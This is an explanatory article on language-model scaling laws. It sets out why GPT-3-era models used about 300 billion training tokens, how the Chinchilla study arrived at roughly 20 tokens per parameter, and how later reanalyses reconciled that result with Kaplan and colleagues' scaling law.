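| Model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters by the formula (billions) | Actual parameters (billions) | Tokens by the formula (billions) | Actual tokens (billions) |
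|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 517 | 175 | 101 | 300 |
| Jurassic-1 | 3,710 | 524 | 178 | 102 | 300 |
| Gopher | 5,830 | 730 | 280 | 115 | 300 |
| MT-NLG | 9,940 | 1,080 | 530 | 133 | 270 |

These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the formula uses an adjusted amount of compute, C_min, and the table uses the actual amount, C. Very large batches waste some compute, since the additional tokens in each batch add little to what the model learns from it. C_min is the compute that would have been enough with very small batches:

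C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size, around which the waste becomes serious. GPT-3's batches had 3.2 million tokens. According to the paper's fits, the critical size is about 14 million tokens for a model trained with this much compute, so the best size falls to about 440 billion parameters. If GPT-3 had trained at the critical batch size, C_min would be half of C and the best size would be about 310 billion. Kaplan and colleagues had little confidence in their estimates of the critical batch size far beyond their experiments, so anything from 310 to 517 billion is a fair reading of the formula, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are well below that range.

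OpenAI did not explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues did mention hardware constraints and the cost of inference as reasons to train a smaller model for longer. They also estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more compute. GPT-3 falls just below that range if the best size was 310 billion parameters, and far below it if the best size was 517 billion.

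### Why developers chose these sizes

Brown and colleagues say that Kaplan and colleagues' analysis of scaling laws led them to train larger models on fewer tokens for GPT-3. Their list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling study, with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. They illustrate the change with two models that each took about 50 petaflop/s-days to train. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from Facebook, has 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens, while a smaller version of GPT-3 has 2.7 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens.

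OpenAI also had a scientific reason to build a very large model. Brown and colleagues wanted to test whether larger models were better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They found that larger models benefited more from such examples. GPT-3's loss also stayed close to the predicted trend with about a hundred times more compute than in the earlier study. This made further scaling look likely to work, but it was weak evidence about how to divide compute between model size and training tokens, because OpenAI did not train a smaller model with GPT-3's full budget for comparison.

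*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected the gains to continue in much larger models.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, chose the parameter counts of its two Jurassic-1 models to match two versions of GPT-3. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) describe the models as baselines inspired by OpenAI's work. They argue that real advances need more than larger networks and more training, but add that "size does matter". Their main changes to GPT-3's design were a vocabulary five times as large and a wider network with 76 layers instead of 96. They based the new shape on a theory of the best depth for a given number of parameters.

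DeepMind's stated aim with Gopher was to measure the effect of scale. Rae and colleagues say they took an established architecture and "pushed model scale". Gopher outperformed the best of the smaller models in its family by more than 25 per cent on 79 of 152 tasks. On a high-school reading test, it scored 71.6 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent for the version with 7.1 billion parameters. However, DeepMind trained both on 300 billion tokens, so Gopher also used about 39 times as much compute. The comparison shows that size and compute together helped a great deal, but not how well a smaller model could have done with the same compute.

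In December 2021, about three months before the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind published evidence that Gopher may have been trained on too little text. When Rae and colleagues plotted loss against parameters on a logarithmic scale, the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but Gopher did not. They suggested that either Gopher was "under-trained" or the trend changed at that size.

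Microsoft and Nvidia were the most direct about wanting a bigger model. Smith and colleagues say that the gains from larger models compelled them to continue the trend, and that their model, MT-NLG, was to their knowledge the largest dense language model yet trained. They describe no test of whether a smaller model trained on more text would have been better.

### How 300 billion tokens became standard

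Brown and colleagues do not say why they chose 300 billion tokens. They could have used more without repeating text. They used less than half of their filtered web data, and they describe the unfiltered data as large enough to train their biggest models without reusing any passage.

OpenAI may have taken GPT-3's token count from the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues give two inconsistent constants for the best number of tokens, 40 billion in the main text and 20 billion in the appendix. If GPT-3 had trained at the critical batch size, the 40 billion constant would give about 280 billion tokens and the 20 billion constant about 150 billion. The larger result is close to what OpenAI used, but only the 20 billion constant fits the paper's formula for model size, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

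AI21 Labs seems to have copied GPT-3's figure of 300 billion training tokens for Jurassic-1. Lieber and colleagues tried to reproduce the structure of GPT-3's training data and used the batch sizes and learning rates that OpenAI had reported for each model size. They also trained on 300 billion tokens, although their tokenizer needs 28 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-3's for the same English text. Jurassic-1 therefore processed roughly 39 per cent more text than GPT-3. Matching the amount of text would have taken only about 215 billion tokens.

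Hoffmann and colleagues say that many large models of the time used about 300 billion tokens because their developers followed Kaplan and colleagues and GPT-3's training setup. Rae and colleagues do not explain why they trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, but Jordan Hoffmann, Jack Rae and several others worked on both papers, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation is close to a first-hand account for Gopher.

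MT-NLG's total of 270 billion tokens is harder to explain. Smith and colleagues call it their target, but they set the learning rate to fall over 340 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of their dataset. At 270 billion, the learning rate was still about a fifth of its peak. They may have planned a longer run and cut it short, though they don't say so. They used GPT-3 as a guide for other settings, and estimated a suitable learning rate by extrapolating from OpenAI's published values.

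Keeping an earlier token count reduced the risk for a developer who could do only one large run, because the setting had already worked, and it made models easier to compare. Both motives are plausible, but only the second has much support in the papers, and only for comparisons within one model family. Rae and colleagues say that training all their models on the same data for the same number of tokens let them isolate the effect of scale.

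When the token count is fixed, all additional compute goes into parameters, which is a larger share than Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG with 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, MT-NLG would have had 2.1 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 1.3 times as many training tokens, but it had three times as many parameters and 10 per cent fewer tokens.

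### Splitting models across chips

None of these models would fit on a single chip. Smith and colleagues calculate that training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or 10.6 terabytes for MT-NLG, while each of their chips had 80 gigabytes. They divided each layer's matrices among eight chips and the sequence of layers among 35 groups of chips, so one copy of the model occupied 280 chips. They ran several copies at once on different text. To do this they used Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron, software that AI21 Labs also built its training system on. DeepMind split Gopher across its own chips with an overhead of only about 10 per cent.

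These methods made models with hundreds of billions of parameters practical, but they don't explain why developers used so few tokens. The same chips could more easily have trained a smaller model on more tokens. The scaling law gave developers a reason to take on the harder engineering, and Kaplan and colleagues called for more work on splitting models across chips because they expected large models to be so important.

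Once a developer had settled on a very large model, training time limited the number of tokens. At the speed Smith and colleagues measured on 3,360 chips, training MT-NLG on its 270 billion tokens would take about 35 days, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 3.8 years.

### Parameter count as a measure of progress

People outside the laboratories often judged progress by parameter count. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from August 2021, called it notable that Jurassic-1 was barely larger than GPT-3, since earlier trends had suggested that any successor would have at least ten times as many parameters. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a "gold rush" for ever larger language models after BERT and charts their parameter counts.

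Developers also emphasized size when they presented their work. The abstracts of the papers on GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and MT-NLG all state the number of parameters, and none gives the number of training tokens. The MT-NLG paper, by Smith and colleagues, opens with a chart of model sizes over time. A company that wanted attention in 2021 had an incentive to announce a larger model than its rivals, and this may have influenced MT-NLG in particular. But no developer gives publicity as a reason, and a developer who was motivated only by the scaling law would also have built a very large model and reported its size.

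## What did the Chinchilla study test and find?

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published DeepMind's estimate of how to divide training compute between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results by three methods and concluded from each that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of the added compute for more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that Gopher had at least four times as many parameters as was best for its training compute.

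DeepMind then tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on nearly five times as many tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every benchmark.

### Matching the learning rate to the length of a run

Because the learning rate affects the final loss, Hoffmann and colleagues set a separate learning-rate schedule for each training length. The rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak at about the end of training. To check this choice, they tried schedules up to five times longer than the run. When a schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse because training stopped while the learning rate was still too high.

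The experiments therefore take a lot of compute. Measuring a model's performance after 10 billion and 100 billion tokens requires two separate training runs, because a model measured at 10 billion tokens during the longer run performs worse than one whose training was planned to end there.

### The lowest loss at each level of compute

One method used loss measurements from throughout each training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times as long as the shortest. They smoothed the loss curves and filled in the gaps between measurements to get each run's loss at any amount of compute. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far.

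They then fitted power laws to these points:

N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50

For Gopher's compute budget, the fit gives an optimal model of 67 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The points with the lowest loss for their compute all came from the last 15 per cent of a training run, which is more evidence that the learning-rate schedule should end when training does.

### Fixed-compute curves

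In another method, Hoffmann and colleagues directly tested which model size is best for a given compute budget. They chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and set the number of tokens so that every model used the same compute.

For each compute budget, the researchers plotted final loss against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola to the resulting valley, and took its lowest point as the best size. In power laws fitted across the nine budgets, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51. The fit for model size gives 63 billion parameters for Gopher's budget.

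DeepMind repeated this analysis on two other datasets, using four compute budgets for each. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. The near-equal split therefore also held outside DeepMind's main training dataset.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that Meta, DeepSeek and many others have since adopted the fixed-compute method. They also found a weakness in the method, which fits parabolas to valleys that aren't exactly parabolic. When they ran it on noise-free losses generated from the Chinchilla study's own formula, it recovered the exponents exactly, but its estimate of the best number of tokens for a budget of 10²⁴ operations was 0.3 to 5.1 per cent too low, depending on how wide a range of model sizes they sampled.

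Those errors are small, but real experiments add others. If the sampled model sizes aren't centred on the lowest point, and the offset varies between budgets, the exponents are wrong too. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published Chinchilla curves. Using data from the real runs, they extrapolated to Gopher's compute budget with both this method and a direct fit of the loss formula. If the direct fit is right, a developer following the fixed-compute estimate would waste 37.9 per cent of the budget, or 12.5 per cent once unsuitable data points are removed. The method provides good evidence for a roughly equal split, but weaker evidence for an exact model size at budgets far beyond those tested.

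### A formula for loss

For the remaining method, Hoffmann and colleagues combined the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted a single formula to them:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it. A/N^α is the additional loss from a limited number of parameters, and would remain even after unlimited training. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow.

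The researchers looked for the five constants that best matched the observed losses, using a measure of error that gives little weight to outliers. A search of this kind can settle on a poor answer if it starts in the wrong place, so they tried a grid of 4,500 starting points. The result was:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Putting Gopher's and Chinchilla's numbers into the formula shows where each model loses accuracy.

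| Model | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited tokens | Predicted total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's additional 210 billion parameters lower its loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla, but its shorter training raises it by 0.09, so its loss is 0.06 higher overall. The constants behind these figures later needed correction. With those in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), Gopher's loss is about 0.03 higher.

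### Deriving the best split

The formula makes it possible to calculate the best split instead of reading it off a graph. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/6N, and the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

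Multiplying by N and writing D for C/6N again gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

To see why, suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger. The loss from limited parameters falls by about α per cent. The developer must also cut the training tokens by about 1 per cent, which raises the loss from limited tokens by about β per cent. The model should be larger if the fall in loss is greater than the rise, and smaller if the rise is greater. At the best size, the two are equal.

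With the published exponents, the compute budget is best split when the loss from limited tokens is 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, times the loss from limited parameters. For Gopher the ratio is 4.8, so by this formula DeepMind put far too much of the budget into parameters.

Solving the condition for N and D gives:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens (0.45 and 0.55 from the rounded values of α and β). Tokens should grow slightly faster than parameters because β is smaller than α. The loss from limited tokens therefore shrinks more slowly than the loss from limited parameters, and the developer has to increase tokens by a larger factor to keep the two in balance.

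### Why the best ratio barely changes

Dividing the solution for D by the solution for N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio changes only slowly with the budget. If they were exactly equal, the exponent of C would be zero and the best ratio would be the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship. The table compares the three methods with the earlier scaling law.

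| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Change in best D/N with ten times the compute | Best size for Gopher's budget (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 67 |
| Fixed-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | up 5% | 63 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | up 20% | 40 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | down 65% | up to 730 |

Small differences in the exponents lead to large differences in the best ratio of tokens to parameters over a wide range of compute. If compute grows a millionfold, the ratio rises by about a third with the exponents from the fixed-compute curves and triples with those from the fitted formula. It falls to less than a five-hundredth of its starting value with the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues.

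Equal exponents keep the ratio constant but don't determine its value, which also depends on A and B. Hoffmann and colleagues list the best number of tokens for models of various sizes, and dividing by the number of parameters gives these ratios:

| Parameters | Lowest loss on training curves | Fixed-compute curves | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
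| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |

The well-known figure of 20 tokens per parameter therefore rounds the results of the two methods that don't rely on the formula. The formula gave a much higher ratio for large models, mainly because of a fitting error. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, they obtained about 20.

The disagreement over size matters less than it seems to, because loss changes little near the optimal model size. For Gopher's compute budget, the published formula gives a loss of 1.931 with 40 billion parameters and 1.937 with 67 billion. The difference is about a tenth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

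The parameter counts behind these fits are also in some doubt. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the reported sizes of all 50 model designs in the study with a standard formula and found differences of up to 15.2 per cent. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. The reported sizes are probably right. The standard formula assumes four attention matrices per layer, but the Chinchilla study used the same architecture as Rae and colleagues' Gopher, which encodes token positions with a method that normally needs a fifth. Counting five matrices reproduces 44 of the 50 reported sizes.

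### A test at small scale

Before the large run, DeepMind compared the two scaling laws at a budget of 10²¹ operations, about a six-hundredth of Gopher's. The optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the law of Kaplan and colleagues, and 2.86 billion under the training-curve method. DeepMind trained models with 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters, which at that budget works out to about 7 and 21 tokens per parameter. Both had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

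This is the best-controlled test in the study, since little apart from the split of compute differed between the models. But the two laws' predictions differ much less at this budget than at Gopher's, so the test couldn't show how much the choice between them matters for a very large model.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They chose the top of that range for their large test model, Chinchilla, partly because a smaller model would have needed more text. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each layer is half as wide, which cuts the number of parameters to a quarter. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion.

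The compute budgets for Chinchilla and Gopher were only approximately equal, but they differed much less than the number of training tokens per parameter, which was 20 for Chinchilla and 1.1 for Gopher.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 |
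| BIG-bench | 62 varied reasoning and language tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading comprehension | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions answered from memory | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | Search-engine questions answered from memory | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 80.8 | 79.2 |
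| PIQA | Physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Both models scored between 32 and 43 per cent in those four, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Chinchilla's average across the whole benchmark was higher than GPT-3's 43.9 per cent and the 63.4 per cent that professional forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later.

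The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge and smallest in common sense. Chinchilla's training data included nearly five times as much text and therefore more facts, which may explain part of this pattern. MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla, beat it on only one common-sense benchmark, PIQA, by 0.2 percentage points.

Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of the compute and memory that Gopher needs to run. It uses about 140 billion operations per token, compared with 560 billion for Gopher. DeepMind did not have to give up quality for this saving, because Gopher had been trained on far too few tokens for its size.

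A model with a poor ratio of tokens to parameters can still outperform one with a better ratio if it is trained with more compute. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, but it used four to five times as much compute as Chinchilla and outperformed it on a range of tasks. In a blog post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), the DeepMind researchers wrote that their methods predicted such a result. They estimated that a better use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a model with 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens.

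### What else changed between the two models

DeepMind changed more than the ratio of tokens to parameters between Gopher and Chinchilla. It replaced Gopher's optimizer, Adam, which calculates the parameter updates, with a variant called AdamW. It kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and changed the tokenizer slightly, keeping 94 per cent of the vocabulary. It also multiplied the peak learning rate by two and a half and halved the batch size. In the training data, it raised the share of books from 27 to 30 per cent and lowered the share of MassiveWeb, its own collection of web pages, from 48 to 45 per cent.

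At least two of these changes, the new optimizer and the more precise parameters, helped. Together they clearly lowered the loss when Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model with and without them. Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher therefore came from changes other than the higher ratio of tokens to parameters. The study does not show how much, because DeepMind did not retrain Gopher with the improved setup. These changes probably don't explain the whole advantage, since the small-scale test also favoured the higher ratio.

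Chinchilla may also have seen more of the test material during training than Gopher did. It predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of the Pile, a public collection of text, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that leakage from the larger training set could have inflated its scores. Its error, measured in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, was 3 per cent lower than Gopher's on web pages and 16 per cent lower on old books from Project Gutenberg. Chinchilla had processed about 420 billion tokens from books, compared with Gopher's 81 billion, so it may have learned more about books in general or seen some of the test books. DeepMind had removed documents that overlapped heavily with its test sets, which reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they considered leakage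 less of a concern.

### How far the result extends

With only two large runs, DeepMind could show that about 20 tokens per parameter is much better than about 1, but not that 20 is best. For example, it did not train a 40-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, or test any budget between the small experiments and Gopher's. It also trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost.

The recommended model size was a long extrapolation, because Gopher's compute budget is about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. From the curves for those nine budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the exponent relating parameters to compute is between 0.462 and 0.534. Over a 190-fold increase in compute, the upper end of that range gives a model nearly 50% larger than the lower end does.

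The experiments also provide little evidence about training on repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues describe all their runs as using less than one epoch of data, and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were about 60 per cent of the dataset's size. However, Chinchilla's training went through MassiveWeb 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. A developer who had to reuse most of a dataset to reach 20 tokens per parameter could not assume that the same formula would hold.

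Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, but their data follow a slight curve. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the compute range, the lines gave different predictions, and the best model size grew more slowly at high compute. Their estimates did not account for this curvature, and they noted that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets. If so, Chinchilla had more parameters than was best for its training compute.

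## Why did the two scaling studies disagree, and does 20 tokens per parameter hold?

Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how quickly the best model size grows with compute, mainly because their method distorted the results for small models. They left out parameters that make up much of a small network and used training settings that suited only larger ones. Researchers who corrected for this found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well in reanalyses of their DeepMind experiments, but the best ratio can differ for other datasets, larger compute budgets and mixture-of-experts models.

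### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses early in long training runs, when the learning rate had hardly begun to fall. Measuring then gives a higher loss, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not show that it changes which model size is best. If it raises every model's loss by a similar amount, the best size for a given compute budget stays the same.

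Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two web text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They started with a close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup and corrected it step by step, measuring each time how the best model size grew with compute.

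| Setup | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

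Differences in learning rate decay were not the main reason the two studies disagreed. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by only 0.03, out of a total fall of 0.34. The last setup kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still came within 0.6 per cent of Chinchilla's exponent of 0.50. Decay did lower the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right to match their schedules to their runs.

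Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation holds up better if the learning-rate "schedule" includes warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Porian and colleagues think that reading is plausible but point out that Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their test.

### How small models distorted the exponent

The exponent is the slope of a line drawn on logarithmic scales through the best model sizes at different budgets. An error that underestimates the best size at low budgets but has little effect at high ones makes the line too steep. Three parts of Kaplan and colleagues' method had this effect.

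One cause of the disagreement was how parameters were counted. A transformer's last layer uses a large matrix to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both their parameter counts and their estimates of compute, probably because it shared its parameters with the embedding table. Looking up a token in that table takes almost no computation, but multiplying by it at the end of the network takes a lot. Leaving out the last layer reduces the parameter count of Porian and colleagues' smallest model from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but lowers that of their largest model by only 8 per cent.

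Warmup was another cause of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of its size. At low compute budgets, the best model would use about that many tokens or fewer in its whole run. Only a smaller model could train on enough tokens to finish warmup within the same budget, so small models with high ratios of tokens to parameters looked better than they should have. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

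The remaining distortion came from the optimizer settings, especially the batch size. With about 524,000 tokens in every batch, the best models at low budgets would train for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also found that small batches needed a higher β₂, which controls how much the optimizer smooths its estimate of recent gradient sizes.

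Kaplan and colleagues knew about the batch-size problem and adjusted their measured exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 to allow for it. Porian and colleagues got 0.717, close to the adjusted figure, when they used their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and warmup.

After all the corrections, the best ratio on RefinedWeb was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter at every budget tested. Porian and colleagues extrapolated their scaling law to Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times their largest budget in these experiments, and got a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. They had tuned their settings on models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio, but they checked their tuning results for this and estimated that the effect was small.

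### Embedding parameters alone

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed Chinchilla's loss formula was correct and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would then have found by counting parameters without embeddings and using only small models.

If transformers keep the same proportions as they grow, the embedding table grows in proportion to the network's width and the rest of the network in proportion to the width cubed. The number of embedding parameters therefore grows as the cube root of the others. Fitting this relationship to DeepMind's models gave:

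total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

where N′ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. At about 10 million, embeddings make up half of the total. In a model with 1,000 parameters outside the embeddings they would make up more than 99 per cent, and in one with 100 billion about 0.2 per cent.

Pearce and Song put this into Chinchilla's formula and solved for the best N′. The result is no longer a power law, because its slope on logarithmic scales changes with size. With the corrected constants described below, the slope is about 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones, with a brief rise in between. They then simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly Kaplan and colleagues' range, and fitted a single power law. Its exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

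They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Switching from one decay schedule per model to several, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49. If the schedule had caused the disagreement, the exponent should have fallen.

Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song agree that how parameters were counted was the largest single cause of the disagreement, and that learning-rate decay mattered little. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the counting is enough to explain the whole gap. But it accounts for nearly 40 per cent of the fall in Porian and colleagues' exponent on RefinedWeb, though that share might have been different if they had made their corrections in another order.

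The two accounts differ partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began with the unadjusted 0.88. Pearce and Song also simulated much smaller models, in which embeddings matter more. Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete because they reproduced the original training setup at close to its original scale. Pearce and Song describe the two sets of findings as complementary.

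These problems would have mattered little in experiments with large models, where embeddings are a tiny share of the network and 3,000 updates are a short warmup. OpenAI measured the slope on small models, where it was misleadingly steep, and extrapolated it to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

### The corrected loss formula

The Chinchilla study had an error of its own. Its two direct methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted loss formula gave far more, about 70 according to Besiroglu and colleagues. To find out why, they reconstructed 245 of DeepMind's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They then fitted the formula again to 240 of them, leaving out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses:

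L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind searched for the constants with a program that adjusts them repeatedly until the fit stops improving. They averaged the error over their training runs instead of adding it up, which made the improvements so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants, as DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The same problem produced implausibly narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

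Rounding made DeepMind's published formula worse. The exponent for tokens was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 raises the part of the predicted loss that comes from limited tokens by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The comparison below uses the unrounded constants, so the differences it shows come from the early stop.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best tokens per parameter, original constants | Best tokens per parameter, corrected constants |
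|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 34 | 22 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 59 | 18 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B's budget) | 85 | 17 |

With the correction, all three of DeepMind's methods support a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget, but the best ratio at other budgets is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponent for parameters at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. An error of that size would change the best ratio by a factor of about 1.3 over a thousandfold change in compute.

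Reconstructing data from a chart also adds some error, since the colours give each loss only to within about 0.01. This error is too small to explain the difference between the fits.

### Errors in the model sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues counted the parameters in DeepMind's models in three ways, and each gave a best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. In each case, the estimated ratio falls slightly as compute grows, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase, but the uncertainty is too large to be confident of a trend.

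They then altered the models' parameter counts to see what would have changed the result. Multiplying every count by the same number raised or lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets. Random errors made the estimate less certain and somewhat higher. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed how the best ratio varied with compute. A fixed amount is a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so it changes the shape of the relationship between size and loss. Subtracting parameters made the best ratio fall as compute grew, much as leaving out embeddings had done in the earlier OpenAI study. Errors that exaggerated the size differences between small and large models had a similar effect.

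Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla paper's advice. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that miscounted parameters are unlikely to have produced the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. They reanalysed the same DeepMind runs each time, so they did not test whether another dataset or training method would give the same figure.

### Why testing one ratio is not enough

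Many developers have adopted the Chinchilla ratio and train all their small test models at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can't tell from such runs whether 20 is the best ratio.

Suppose every run has k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If the exponents α and β are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes:

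L = (A + B/k^α)/N^α + E

The runs then determine the sum A + B/k^α, but not A and B separately. Many pairs of values fit equally well, and each pair implies a different best ratio. Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, but they are often so close that small errors in the data change A and B greatly. The fitted law may still predict the loss of larger models well at k tokens per parameter while failing at other ratios.

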